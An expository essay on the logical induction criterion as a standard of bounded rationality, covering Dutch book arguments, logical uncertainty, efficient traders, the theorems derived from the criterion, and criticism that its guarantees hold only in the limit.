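# Asymptotic non-exploitability as a standard of bounded rationality

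## What it means to be unexploitable in the limit

Asymptotic non-exploitability is a standard for judging the beliefs of a reasoner with limited computing power. It draws on an old idea about probability, that a person's degrees of belief are the prices at which they will take bets. A reasoner meets the standard if no practical betting strategy with limited losses can win an unlimited amount from it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed the best-known version, the logical induction criterion, by relaxing a much stricter rule that nobody can ever make a sure profit from the reasoner. The relaxed rule applies only in the limit, so a reasoner can satisfy it even if a strategy wins from it every day for a million days and then never again. People disagree about whether such a lenient rule can be the right norm for anyone who has to act on a particular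 day.

### The price of a digit of pi

If someone has not computed the 87,653rd digit of pi, one half seems the obvious probability for them to give the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd", even though the digit is not random and they may know how to compute it.

Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish two kinds of ignorance. Suppose someone knows exactly which program a computer runs but cannot predict its output. If an unseen coin toss determined the program's input, thinking harder will not help, and the person has to look at the coin. If the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd, the person has all the information and lacks only the computation. This second kind is logical uncertainty, and people often assign sensible-looking probabilities to it. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives the example of a very large number N that nobody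 has tested for divisors, where a reasonable guess at the probability that N is prime is 1/ln N. Most people would likewise give each possible value of the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of pi a probability of about a tenth, even though mathematicians have not proved that pi's digits are evenly spread.

Ordinary probability theory does not allow these probabilities. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is odd. Then "1+1=2" implies that it is odd, because a provable sentence follows from anything, so we must be at least as sure that the digit is odd as we are that 1+1=2. If the digit is even, the same reasoning makes the probability of "odd" zero. A probability of one half is therefore wrong in either case, and avoiding the error requires knowing the digit.

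This idealisation is called logical omniscience, meaning that the reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Eells (1990), in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, gives an exact form of it. Every logical truth has probability 1, and when two sentences are logically incompatible, the probability that one or the other holds is the sum of their probabilities. Together with the requirement that no probability is negative, these conditions are the usual probability axioms, so a user of the theory cannot drop the idealisation. It matters outside mathematics too because, as Bloom and Demski note in *Logical Uncertainty*, anyone who updates on evidence by Bayes' rule needs the probability of the evidence given each hypothesis, and so must know what each hypothesis implies.

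### The bookmaker's argument

A large part of the case for accepting such demanding axioms is an argument about betting that goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who published it in 1931 and 1937. Suppose a person's probability for a sentence is the price, in dollars, at which they will buy or sell a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by the person's own probabilities, that together lose the person money whatever happens. *A Dutch Book theorem for partial subjective probability* (2014) states this formally. A bet of size r on a sentence at price x returns r(V − x), where V is 1 in worlds where the sentence is true and 0 in the others, and a set of bets is a Dutch book if its total return is negative in every world. The theorem is that prices that allow no Dutch book must obey the axioms of probability.

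The proof requires omniscience at one step. Suppose a sentence is true in every world and a reasoner prices it at x dollars, where x is less than 1. If the reasoner sells a share at that price, they receive x dollars and owe a dollar in every world, so they are certain to lose 1 − x dollars. Anyone who prices a logical truth below a dollar is therefore open to a Dutch book. In the digit example, if the digit is odd, then "the digit is odd" is true in every logically possible world, and a bookmaker who has done the computation can pay our reasoner 50 cents for a share that is certain to be worth a dollar. As Eells points out, the bookmaker needs only logical and mathematical skill, with no inside information about the world, and one logical fact that the reasoner lacks is enough.

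It seems harsh to call someone irrational on these grounds. L. J. Savage complained that a person who must bet on a remote digit of pi would have to compute it to comply with the theory, even if the computing costs more than the prize. Hacking (1967) argued that this complaint was entirely general. I. J. Good had already proposed, in 1950, a weaker form of coherence that limited reasoners might meet. Hacking suggested holding people only to the logical relations they know about, and matching them against a bookmaker who knows no more than they do. Eells thought this asked too little, because it counts people as rational so long as they are unaware of their own incoherence, however obvious it is to everyone else. He wanted the line between what a rational person must notice and what they may miss to depend on how complex the logical facts are, but he left the measure of complexity for others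 to supply.

Eells had in mind sorting logical facts by complexity, but Garrabrant and colleagues limit the complexity of the bookmaker's strategies. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter statement of the same theory, describes the result as a weakened "no Dutch book" rule that covers only bookmakers whose strategies a computer can work out in a reasonable time. The theory also weakens the rule by forbidding only unlimited winnings, and this causes most of the controversy.

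### Prices, traders and the worlds still possible

The formal setting divides time into days numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A *deductive process* is a computable procedure that maintains a public list of proved sentences. It can add finitely many sentences each day and never removes any. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a public database. In their standard example, the list on day n holds every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters.

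The reasoner assigns probabilities to sentences, including those the process has not reached. Its probabilities form a *market*, in which every sentence has a price between 0 and 1 each day. The price is the cost in dollars of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 0.75 on day 40 means that the reasoner gives the sentence a probability of 75% that day. The reasoner can give any sentence a different price on a later day, so it can change its mind by thinking, without any new observation of the world.

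A *trader* is a strategy for betting against this market. Each day it sees the prices so far and buys or sells any number of shares at that day's prices. Buying three shares in one sentence at 40 cents and selling two in another at 30 cents costs 60 cents in total. The size of each order must vary continuously with the prices, so that even for a sentence like "my price is below 50 cents" there is some price at which a trader neither buys nor sells. An *efficient* trader is one that a computer can run in polynomial time, meaning that some fixed power of n, such as n³ or n⁵⁰, limits the number of steps it takes to compute the orders for day n. The time allowed therefore grows from day to day, but never exponentially. Garrabrant and colleagues chose this class mostly for convenience. A stricter limit, such as n² steps, would give a weaker standard that a reasoner could meet with less computing.

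The definition values a trader's shares in every world that is still possible. A world is any assignment of "true" or "false" to all sentences. It is possible on day n if it makes every sentence published so far true and respects the words "and", "or" and "not", so that A and "not A" never have the same truth value. Many of these worlds contradict mathematics. For example, before the process has published anything about the digit of pi, the digit is odd in some possible worlds and even in others, and arithmetic rules out one of these groups. Nobody with limited computing power can tell which, so both groups remain until the process excludes one.

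Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate trading with a single day's orders. The market prices "1+1=2" at 90 cents, "1+1≠2" at 5 cents and Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) at 98 cents. The trader buys four shares of the first and sells three of the second and one of the third, spending a net 2.47 dollars.

| "1+1=2" | Goldbach's conjecture | What the shares are worth | After the outlay of 2.47 |
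|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 4 − 1 = 3 | +0.53 |
| true | false | 4 | +1.53 |
| false | true | −3 − 1 = −4 | −6.47 |
| false | false | −3 | −5.47 |

Until the deductive process publishes "1+1=2", all four rows count, and the trader's possible net worth ranges from a loss of 6.47 to a gain of 1.53. Publishing it rules out the last two rows, and the trader is then ahead in every remaining world, even though Goldbach's conjecture is still open.

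Now collect all the numbers of this kind that ever arise for one trader, over all days and all worlds possible on those days. With $T_i$ for the trader's orders on day i and $\mathbb{W}$ for a world, the collection is

$$\Big\{\ \mathbb{W}\big(T_1 + T_2 + \dots + T_n\big)\ :\ n \ge 1,\ \ \mathbb{W}\text{ still possible on day } n\ \Big\}.$$

The trader *exploits* the market if this set is bounded below but not above. This means that the trader's possible losses never exceed some fixed amount, on any day and in any world still possible, while its possible gains have no upper limit. The *logical induction criterion* (from here on, the criterion) is that no efficient trader exploits the market. A market that meets it is a *logical inductor*.

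A trader exploits the market only if its possible gains are unbounded and its possible losses are bounded. Suppose the deductive process never settles a sentence, the price stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. After n days the trader is up n/2 dollars in the worlds where the sentence is true and down n/2 dollars in the worlds where it is false. Its possible gains are unbounded, but so are its possible losses, so it is just gambling. The same purchases at the same price are exploitation if the sentence is "1+1=2". Say the process publishes that sentence on day 100. The trader could have lost at most 49.50 dollars in the first 99 days, and from day 100 on it is ahead by n/2 dollars in every remaining world.

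A trader can exploit a market even if it never receives its gains in cash. Garrabrant and colleagues describe two sentences, neither of which can be proved, although it can be proved that at least one is true. A trader buys ten shares of one at 20 cents and ten of the other at 30 cents, for a total of five dollars. Once the process has published the statement that at least one is true, the portfolio is worth at least ten dollars in every possible world, though neither sentence will ever be settled. If the trader can repeat this indefinitely, that is also exploitation.

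The main theorem of *Logical Induction* is that for every deductive process, some computable market meets the criterion. The proof gives an algorithm that sets the market's prices against a growing pool of traders.

### A third and a third

The smallest example of an exploitable market involves a single sentence A, which can be any sentence. Suppose a reasoner prices both A and "not A" at 1/3, today and every day after.

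A trader buys one share of each. The pair costs 2/3 of a dollar. In every possible world exactly one of the two sentences is true, so the pair is worth exactly one dollar, and the trader is 1/3 of a dollar better off. This is an ordinary Dutch book, and finding it takes no deduction beyond the meaning of "not". If the trader repeats the order daily, its net worth after n days is n/3 in every world, and the set in the definition is

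$$\left\{\tfrac13,\ \tfrac23,\ 1,\ \tfrac43,\ \dots\right\}.$$

The trader's net worth never falls below 1/3 and has no upper bound. The trader also needs almost no computation, since it places the same order every morning. The market therefore fails the criterion.

Another trader places that order only on the first ten days. Its net worth climbs to 10/3, about 3.33 dollars, and stays there. Because its net worth has a ceiling, this trader does not exploit the market, even though it made a riskless profit on each of those ten days. The market still fails because the persistent trader exploits it. But if the reasoner prices both sentences at 1/2 from day 11 on, a pair costs a dollar and is worth a dollar, so the persistent trader's net worth also stops at 3.33 dollars and neither trader exploits the market.

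The reasoner can take any finite number of days to correct its prices. If it takes a million, the persistent trader makes about 333,333 dollars, which is as acceptable under the criterion as 3.33. The stakes can also be any size. A trader who bought a thousand pairs a day in the ten-day version would make about 3,333 dollars, and its profit would still be bounded. Under the classical rule, the reasoner fails on day one over a third of a dollar, whereas under the criterion it fails only if a trader's profits grow without bound.

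### A ceiling for each trader

What the criterion promises depends on the order of "for every" and "there is". Written out, it runs:

If an efficient trader's net worth has a floor, it also has a single ceiling that it never exceeds, on any day or in any world still possible on that day.

Each efficient trader with a floor must also have a ceiling, but the ceiling may depend on the trader. No market could guarantee a single ceiling for all such traders without some limit on their stakes. Suppose a trader buys one share of an unsettled sentence at 50 cents and then stops trading. It has a floor, and in some possible worlds it is up 50 cents. A trader that buys a million such shares also has a floor, and is up half a million dollars in the same worlds. The stakes would have to be fixed before a common ceiling made sense.

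The distinction that matters more for bounded rationality concerns time. The criterion does imply something about days, though the wording never mentions one. Keep a running record of the highest net worth that a given trader has reached in any possible world. The record never falls, and under the criterion it never passes the ceiling, so it has to level off: there is a day after which it rises by less than one further cent in total. Every efficient trader with a floor has such a day. This is a *pointwise guarantee*, a promise that holds for each trader from some day on, where the day may differ from trader to trader. A *uniform guarantee* would hold for all traders from one and the same day on. With traders numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the difference looks like this:

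- Pointwise only: trader 1 has finished winning by day 10, trader 2 by day 100, trader k by day 10<sup>k</sup>.
- Uniform: every trader has finished winning by day 1,000.

In the pointwise case, every trader eventually stops winning, but on any given day the guarantee still allows nearly all of them to win. From the guarantee alone, then, one cannot infer anything about how much a particular trader can take from the reasoner the next day.

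A market that meets the criterion cannot keep making mistakes in a pattern simple enough for one efficient trader to track, even if each mistake is temporary and offers only a finite profit. Suppose a market prices A₁ and "not A₁" at a third of a dollar each until day 10, A₂ and "not A₂" at a third each until day 100, and so on down a list of sentences, eventually correcting each pair. A trader who sticks to one pair can make only a bounded profit. But if the list is easy to write down, another trader can buy the n-th pair on day n, while it is still badly priced. That trader makes a third of a dollar every day without risk, so the market fails the criterion. Mistakes can keep recurring only if no single efficient trader can keep exploiting them, for instance because spotting each new one takes a program with a higher power of n in its running time than the last.

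Opinions differ on how much reassurance this gives. Some consider the criterion a good minimal standard, because any competent reasoner should meet it and a surprising amount of sensible behaviour follows from it alone. Others find it too weak, because it allows a reasoner to hold any beliefs at all for any finite length of time, and people only ever use beliefs at finite times. A third view is that the criterion is sound but needs added bounds, either on how much a given trader can win or on how long the winning can last.

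## The case for the criterion as a minimal, unifying standard

Defenders of the criterion as a minimal standard usually start from the lack of any agreed test for good reasoning about unproved claims. Since at least 1950, writers on the subject have mostly listed things a good reasoner would do. I. J. Good wanted the reasoner's probabilities to be computable and roughly consistent. L. J. Savage wanted it to give remote digits of pi their natural odds, and Jaakko Hintikka thought someone who knows a thing should also know that she knows it. Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 such demands, or desiderata. They designed their algorithm to meet only two and proved that ten others follow.

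### The seventeen demands

| | Demand | What a good reasoner does | Does the 2016 algorithm meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computability | Assigns and refines probabilities by a method a computer can run | Yes, by design |
| 2 | Coherence in the limit | Would obey the probability axioms after thinking for ever | Yes, it follows |
| 3 | Approximate coherence | Gives related claims probabilities that fit together before it can prove any of them | Yes, it follows |
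| 4 | Statistical patterns | Uses the rate at which similar claims are true when it has nothing better | Yes, it follows |
| 5 | Calibration | Is right about 30% of the time when it says 30% | Yes, it follows |
| 6 | Non-dogmatism | Avoids certainty without a proof or disproof | Yes, it follows |
| 7 | Uniform non-dogmatism | Gives a positive probability to any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list | Yes, it follows |
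| 8 | Universal induction | Eventually rivals Solomonoff's ideal predictor | Yes, it follows |
| 9 | Approximate Bayesianism | Has conditional probabilities that roughly obey Bayes' rule | Yes, it follows |
| 10 | Introspection | Knows what it believes | Yes, it follows |
| 11 | Self-trust | Expects its later beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones | Yes, it follows |
| 12 | Approximate inexploitability | Loses to no practical Dutch book | Yes, by design |
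| 13 | Learning general laws | Approaches certainty in a true general law as it sees all the instances | No |
| 14 | Efficiency | Runs fast enough to be useful | No |
| 15 | Decision rationality | Spends its effort on the claims that matter to a decision | No |
| 16 | Impossible suppositions | Answers sensibly when asked what would follow from a mathematical falsehood | Unclear |
| 17 | Old evidence | Gives a new theory credit for explaining facts already known | Unclear |

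Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor in 1964. It predicts any sequence nearly as well as the best computer program for that sequence, but no computer can run it.

No reasoner could meet all 17 demands. Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964 that belief in a general law should approach certainty as the checked cases approach all cases. For example, someone who checks one even number after another and finds that each is the sum of two primes should approach certainty that all even numbers are. No computable reasoner can do this for every general law and also be coherent in the limit. Sawin and Demski proved in 2013 that the conflict remains even under a very weak form of coherence if the reasoner must also avoid dogmatism. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore dropped Gaifman's requirement. Hutter and co-authors had kept it in a 2013 proposal, but no computer can even approximate their probabilities.

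Both unclear cases involve consequences of claims that a reasoner has not worked out. David Corfield, a philosopher of mathematics, gave a good example of the old-evidence problem in a comment on Yuan's post. Someone derives a formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off and is 50% sure of it. A friend points out that setting the height to zero gives the correct area of a flat ring. The person already knew the ring's area but had not noticed that the formula produces it. If they had put 10% on the formula being wrong but still passing this test, Bayes' rule raises their confidence to 0.5/0.6, about 83%. A logically omniscient reasoner could never gain confidence this way, because it would already know everything the formula implies.

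### One demand, many rules

The classical Dutch book argument derives every axiom of probability from the single demand that an agent avoid a sure loss. For each axiom, it gives a set of bets that guarantees a loss for anyone who breaks it. The argument for the criterion has the same form but uses efficient traders instead of sets of bets. To derive a property, Garrabrant and colleagues suppose that a market lacks it and construct an efficient trader that exploits the market.

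The proof of non-dogmatism uses a simple trader. Suppose the deductive process can never disprove some sentence, but its price sinks towards zero anyway. A trader with one dollar buys a share when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. It never spends more than its dollar, but the number of shares it holds grows without limit. Each share is worth a dollar in any possible world where the sentence is true, and at least one such world always remains, so the trader's possible gains are unbounded. A logical inductor cannot be exploited this way, so its price for such a sentence cannot settle at zero.

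Garrabrant and colleagues treat the derivation of ten demands from two as evidence for the criterion, just as the derivation of the axioms is part of the case for ordinary probability theory. This is some evidence, because most of the demands are much older than the criterion and were proposed by people who were not thinking about polynomial-time traders. But Garrabrant and colleagues had to turn each informal demand into a theorem, and the theorem is often weaker than the demand. For example, the informal demand of non-dogmatism is that a reasoner is never certain of a sentence without proof, but the theorem covers only the limit of the sentence's price. A logical inductor remains one after any change to its prices on finitely many days, so it can be certain of an unproved sentence for a while.

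### More than coherence in the limit

The criterion would add little if it implied only that probabilities become coherent in the limit, because Abram Demski had already published a computable method with that property in 2012. Getting theorems right in the limit is easy. A reasoner can give every sentence probability 0, search through all possible proofs, and raise a sentence's probability to 1 when it finds a proof. It will eventually believe every theorem, but only after finding a proof.

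Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the gap with a computer program, prg, that takes a whole number and prints another. The sentences "prg(7)=0" and "prg(7)=1" cannot both be true, but a reasoner could give both 100% probability until it has run prg on 7, then correct itself, and still be coherent in the limit. It could even do this for every input, giving 100% to both "prg(n)=0" and "prg(n)=1" on day n and correcting each pair once it has run prg on n. It would still be coherent in the limit, because every sentence eventually gets the right probability.

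A trader can exploit this reasoner by selling one share of each sentence on day n, for a total of two dollars. The trader can never owe more than two dollars on a pair, so it cannot lose money. Once the process has established that prg(n) has only one value, the trader owes at most one dollar on that pair and is at least a dollar ahead in every possible world. Its gains grow without limit as the process works through the inputs, so the reasoner fails the criterion. A reasoner that made this mistake only about prg(7) could still satisfy it.

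The general theorem covers any pattern of this kind that a computer can write down efficiently. Suppose a program generates groups of seven sentences, and exactly three in each group are provably true, but it is hard to find out which three. The seven prices for the n-th group on day n will add up to nearly 3 once n is large enough. The price of a single sentence may still change a great deal as the reasoner learns more, but the other prices will change too, keeping the sum near 3.

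### Believing theorems before their proofs

Four of the theorems show what the criterion implies before the limit. They all concern efficient lists, which are sequences of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … where a computer can write down the n-th sentence in time polynomial in n. The sentences themselves may still be extremely hard to prove.

*Provability induction* is the theorem that if every sentence on an efficient list is provable, the price of φₙ on day n tends to 1. For every margin ε above zero there is a day N such that

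$$\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n) > 1-\varepsilon \quad \text{for all } n > N,$$

where $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n)$ is the price of the n-th sentence on day n. The theorem does not limit how late N can be.

Suppose a program prg outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but no single proof covers all inputs. For each n, one can prove the sentence "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" by running the program, which might take longer than the age of the universe. Writing the sentence takes almost no time. For all large enough n, a logical inductor is nearly certain of the n-th sentence by day n, however long the program would run. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy's dealings with Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced theorems without rigorous proofs. After verifying enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust later ones that he had no way to check.

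To see why this follows from the criterion, suppose a market does not learn the pattern, so the price of the day's sentence is below 90 cents on infinitely many days. A trader can then proceed as follows.

1. Wait for a day a on which φ_a costs less than 90 cents, and buy one share.
2. Hold the share until the deductive process publishes φ_a. The share is then worth a dollar in every possible world, so the trader has gained at least 10 cents.
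3. Return to step 1.

The trader never holds more than one unproved share, which cost it less than 90 cents, so its net worth never falls below −90 cents. The price falls below 90 cents infinitely often, so the trader can always buy again. After k rounds it is at least k × 10 cents ahead in every possible world, so its net worth grows without limit.

The trader must also be efficient, and its orders must vary continuously with the price. It is efficient because it only has to write down φₙ and check whether the process has published the sentence it holds, which it can do by simulating the process for a few steps each day. It may learn of a proof late, but it only needs every round to end eventually. Instead of switching abruptly at 90 cents, it can buy a fraction of a share that grows continuously from nothing at 91 cents to a whole share at 90. This lowers its profit by at most a cent per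 share. The trader therefore exploits the market, so the market is not a logical inductor. The same argument works for any margin in place of 10 cents, so the price must tend to 1.

This trader makes money very slowly. Suppose the first sentence takes 1 day to prove, the second 10 days, the third 100 days, and so on. If the trader first buys on day 5, the proof arrives on day 10,000. If it buys again that day, the next proof arrives on day 10<sup>9999</sup>, and by then the trader has made about 20 cents. The pace does not matter for the theorem, and Garrabrant and colleagues say that they chose this trader to keep the proof simple and that a cleverer one would profit faster.

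### Digits nobody can predict

Savage's demand about pi requires a list of sentences whose only exploitable pattern is how often they are true. Garrabrant and colleagues use "the Ack(n,n)-th digit of pi is a 7", where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that nobody could in practice compute these digits beyond the first few values of n. Their theorem assumes that a tenth of the sentences are true in the long run, and that the proportion is also a tenth on every infinite selection that an efficient method can pick out, even one that uses the market's own prices. Under these assumptions, the price of the n-th sentence on day n tends to 10 cents. Much later the process will compute the digit, and the price will go to $0 or $1.

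Suppose instead that the price on day n is above 12 cents infinitely often. A trader can sell one share on such a day, wait for the process to settle the digit, then sell again at the next chance. It receives more than 12 cents a share and pays out a dollar about one time in ten, so it gains more than 2 cents a share on average. A run of sevens can cause only limited losses, because the days on which the trader sells are a selection of the kind the theorem assumes, so the proportion of sevens on them converges to a tenth. The trader also never has more than one bet open. If the price is too low infinitely often, the trader buys instead. Yuan gives the same explanation informally, saying that a bookmaker could otherwise make money by betting on more and more digits.

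The theorem therefore gives a principled reason for the obvious answer of one tenth. A reasoner who was almost sure, for no reason, that a remote digit was a 9 would break no rule of logic if the digit happened to be 9. But a reasoner who kept making such guesses would lose money forever to a very simple strategy.

### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. The criterion guarantees a version of this for any efficiently generated list of sentences that the process can settle as true or false. If the day's sentence is priced between 75 and 85 cents on infinitely many days, and the proportion of true sentences on those days converges, its limit is between 75% and 85%. If the proportion doesn't converge, it still returns to that range, or arbitrarily close to it, infinitely often. The guarantee applies to the running proportion,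 not to any single day.

Garrabrant and colleagues needed the second clause because good forecasts can have a terrible record. Suppose sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and each block has its own remote digit of pi. If the digit is even, every sentence in the block is true, and if it is odd, every sentence is false. A reasoner who cannot compute the digits should give every sentence 50%. But if a block of a billion sentences turns out to be true, at least 90% of the sentences so far are true, because the earlier blocks together hold only about 111 million. The reasoner's forecasts then look absurd, even though 50% was the right forecast for each sentence.

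If the proportion does converge, and only 60% of the 80-cent sentences turn out to be true, a trader can sell shares in them for at least 75 cents and expect to pay out 60. Because some sentences will take a very long time to be decided, the trader has to limit its stake. It can spread a single share over a long run of these sentences, wait until the process has decided them all, and then start on a run so long that the earlier sentences hardly affect the average. Once the proportion is close to 60%, each run earns about 15 cents or more.

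Calibration alone is a weak standard, because a forecaster can fake it. If too few of your 80% forecasts are coming true, you can improve your calibration by assigning 80% to some statements you know are true. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove the stronger result that prices have no lasting bias on any efficiently chosen sequence of sentences, provided that the proportion of truths in the sequence converges.

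### Trust in one's later beliefs

If you knew that you would be convinced tomorrow that Miss Scarlet was the murderer, you ought to be convinced today. Ordinary probability theory guarantees this for reasoners who learn by observation, and the criterion gives an approximate version for reasoners who learn by thinking. For any efficient list of sentences and any later day that is easy enough to compute, such as tomorrow or day 2ⁿ, the theorem is roughly that

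$$\mathbb{P}_{\text{now}}\big(\phi \mid \mathbb{P}_{\text{later}}(\phi) > p\big) \gtrsim p,$$

with an error that vanishes as n grows. If you ask a logical inductor how likely a sentence is, supposing that it will later give that sentence more than 95%, it will answer with at least about 95%, even if it now thinks the sentence unlikely.

Suppose the market charges 40 cents for a share in "the later price of φ will be above 95 cents". If it trusts its later prices, it should charge at least 0.95 × 40 = 38 cents for a share in "φ is true and its later price will be above 95 cents". Suppose it charges only 30. The trader buys one share of the combined sentence for 30 cents and sells 0.95 of a share in the claim about the later price for 38 cents, which leaves it with 8 cents. If the later price of φ is not above 95 cents, both holdings are worthless and the trader keeps the 8 cents. If the later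 price is above 95 cents, the trader sells a share of φ itself. This sale cancels its combined share and brings in enough to cover the 95 cents it owes, so it still keeps at least 8 cents. If the market misprices infinitely many sentences on the list in this way, the trader can repeat the trade without limit.

The exact theorem is a little weaker than the formula because the formula fails for sentences such as "my price on the later day will be below 50 cents". If the later price is exactly 50 cents, that sentence is false, and a reasoner who knows this should price it at zero, whatever its later self believes. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore replace the sharp threshold with one that phases in gradually. A logical inductor can then trust its later beliefs in general, but not on a paradox designed to defeat them. Mathematicians had long wanted something similar for formal proof, but the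 incompleteness results of the 1930s ruled out the strong versions.

### Necessary, sufficient or unifying

A reader could take these theorems to show that the criterion is necessary for good reasoning, that it is sufficient, or that it unifies requirements that people had previously only listed. The theorems bear on these claims very differently.

Ten demands follow from one criterion that a computable market can meet, which directly supports the case for unification. This struck independent readers in 2016. Yuan, writing on the *n-Category Café*, a group blog about mathematics, physics and philosophy, found the condition surprisingly useful for such a weak one and hoped that it might explain how mathematicians use informal probabilistic arguments for conjectures. Aaronson (2016), in *Stuff That's Happened*, a post on his theoretical computer science blog, called the work sophisticated and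 recommended it to anyone who had wondered how a Bayesian could bet on Goldbach's conjecture. He also said that he could not do it justice in a paragraph, so his comments were praise rather than an assessment. He was also a sympathetic reader, since Garrabrant and colleagues name his earlier argument that logical uncertainty calls for complexity theory as one of their inspirations.

None of the proponents quoted here claims that the criterion is sufficient for good reasoning. Garrabrant and colleagues write that it captures "a portion of what it means to do good reasoning" about logical facts, and they kept the same wording in their shorter 2017 paper. Corfield suggested in the comments on Yuan's post that the rest might include analogy, since mathematicians' hunches depend heavily on it. Euler, for example, treated (sin x)/x as if it were a polynomial and found the sum of the reciprocals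 of the square numbers, long before anyone could justify the step.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, replied that a logical inductor does pick up some analogies. If the n-th sentences on two efficient lists are usually both true or both false, their prices will come to track each other, except where the reasoner can do better. The mathematician Mike Shulman doubted that many real analogies come as two neatly matched lists, and Benson-Tilsen agreed. He added that if mathematicians follow some mental procedure for making creative leaps, then presumably an efficient trader could use it too, which would force the prices to be at least as accurate as the mathematicians. That is a large assumption, and even if it holds, it implies only that the prices will catch up eventually, without explaining how to make the leap.

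Calling the criterion minimal implies that good reasoning requires it, which the ten theorems do not establish. They show that any logical inductor is calibrated and trusts its later beliefs, but not that any reasoner with these properties is a logical inductor. The case for necessity rests on the betting argument. If an efficient trader exploits a reasoner, a fixed, reasonably fast program can find a pattern in the reasoner's mistakes, and the reasoner goes on making those mistakes forever. It is hard to call that good reasoning, at least if the reasoner has enough computing power to run the program. A reasoner too slow to run it has an excuse, but a weaker version of the criterion, with slower traders, could still apply to it.

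In a comment on Aaronson's post, Matt Leifer called logical omniscience a pseudo-problem. On his reading, the Dutch book argument only forbids bets that the agent believes are sure to lose, so a mathematician may bet on the Riemann hypothesis without being irrational, even if it turns out to be provable. This is close to Hacking's proposal to hold people only to the logical relations they know about. Another commenter, Corey, replied that the problem does not depend on bets, because Cox's theorem derives the rules of probability from conditions on degrees of plausibility, and those rules require logical omniscience.

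Leifer's reading explains why a mathematician may be unsure of a theorem. But it also allows the reasoner to give 100% to both "prg(n)=0" and "prg(n)=1", provided that it never comes to believe that the two exclude each other, even after the process has settled a million such pairs. Leifer accepts such consequences because he thinks that no rule of rationality requires anyone to learn from experience. For him, the theorems describe what a person's beliefs must be like if inductive reasoning about mathematics is to make sense to that person. Anyone who thinks that a reasoner should learn from a million corrected mistakes has a reason to want a stronger standard, which the criterion provides.

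### The value of an existence proof

The last part of the case is that a computable logical inductor exists. Sensible-looking demands can contradict each other, as the demand for learning general laws shows, so nobody knew that the first twelve were compatible until someone presented a computable method that meets them all. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the criterion as strong but feasible.

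The construction is short. Suppose a single trader's orders vary continuously with the prices. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, on any day there are prices at which this trader buys only at a dollar and sells only at zero, so it cannot gain in any world. The 2016 algorithm searches by brute force for prices close enough to these that the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, so its total gain never reaches a dollar. The algorithm combines all efficient traders into one such trader. It cannot determine which programs run in polynomial time, so it lists all pairs of a program and a polynomial and stops each program at the polynomial's time limit. It limits each trader's losses with a budget and scales down the orders of traders later in the list. If any efficient trader exploited the market, the combined trader would too. The combined trader's total gain never reaches a dollar, so no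 efficient trader exploits the market.

In the discussion under Yuan's post, Nate Soares, another of the authors, described how this result could be used. The mathematician John Baez had suggested that a theory of probability for mathematics should learn from economists' work on bounded rationality, which takes into account the time and computation that reasoning takes. Soares hoped that logical induction would lead to such a theory, because it models a finite but very large reasoner with reasonable beliefs about mathematics. One could then ask which results of game theory hold for such reasoners, or how they should choose which computations to run. Such results are useful in the same way that it is useful for statisticians to know what a method does with unlimited data. But an existence proof shows only that the demands are compatible, not that they are the right ones.

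Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge the algorithm's defects. It uses its resources inefficiently, and its running time is not well defined until someone fixes the order in which it considers traders and candidate prices. It has no procedure for choosing what to reason about. Its good properties hold only in the limit or asymptotically, "with poor convergence bounds", and Garrabrant and colleagues accept that people may reasonably disagree about how well it meets a demand when the errors shrink slowly. They conclude that it is "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". A better algorithm might be more efficient, but the reliance on the limit is harder to remove because it comes from the definition of exploitation, and every logical inductor shares it.

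## The case that the criterion is too weak

The most thorough criticism of the criterion appeared in a post on Tumblr. In 2017 Tarn Fletcher linked to it on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a site for mathematical research on reasoning agents, under the heading *some criticisms of the logical induction paper*. The critic, who gave his name as Robert, or Rob, joined the long discussion that followed. He accepted the theorems but disagreed with Garrabrant and colleagues' reasons for finding their definitions promising. He objected mainly to the definition of exploitation, which depends only on whether a trader's possible gains stay finite. He thought this too weak to pick out reasoners that do well at any finite time. He could infer nothing about a program's finite-time behaviour from learning that it was a logical inductor.

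### Any finite number of days

Garrabrant and colleagues had themselves proved an exact version of this claim, which they call *closure under finite perturbations*. If two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, either both meet the criterion or neither does.

Suppose that markets P and P′ have the same prices from day N on, and that an efficient trader exploits P. We need an efficient trader that exploits P′. The original trader may not, because its orders can depend on old prices. If it bases each day's order partly on the price of some sentence on day 1, changing that one price alters its orders forever. We can instead use a copy of the trader that receives P's prices for the days before N in place of those of P′.

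1. Wherever the trader's strategy refers to a price from before day N, write in the price from P as a fixed number. The copy then trades in P′ as if the early prices had been those of P.
2. From day N on, the copy places the same orders as the original, at the same prices.
3. Before day N, the copy buys and sells the same numbers of shares as the original but pays the prices of P′. Every price is between zero and a dollar, so the two bills differ by at most a dollar for each share.

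If the original traded 5,000 shares before day N, the copy's net worth is always within 5,000 dollars of the original's, in every possible world. The original's net worth is bounded below but not above, so the copy's is too, and the copy exploits P′. The same argument with the markets swapped proves the converse.

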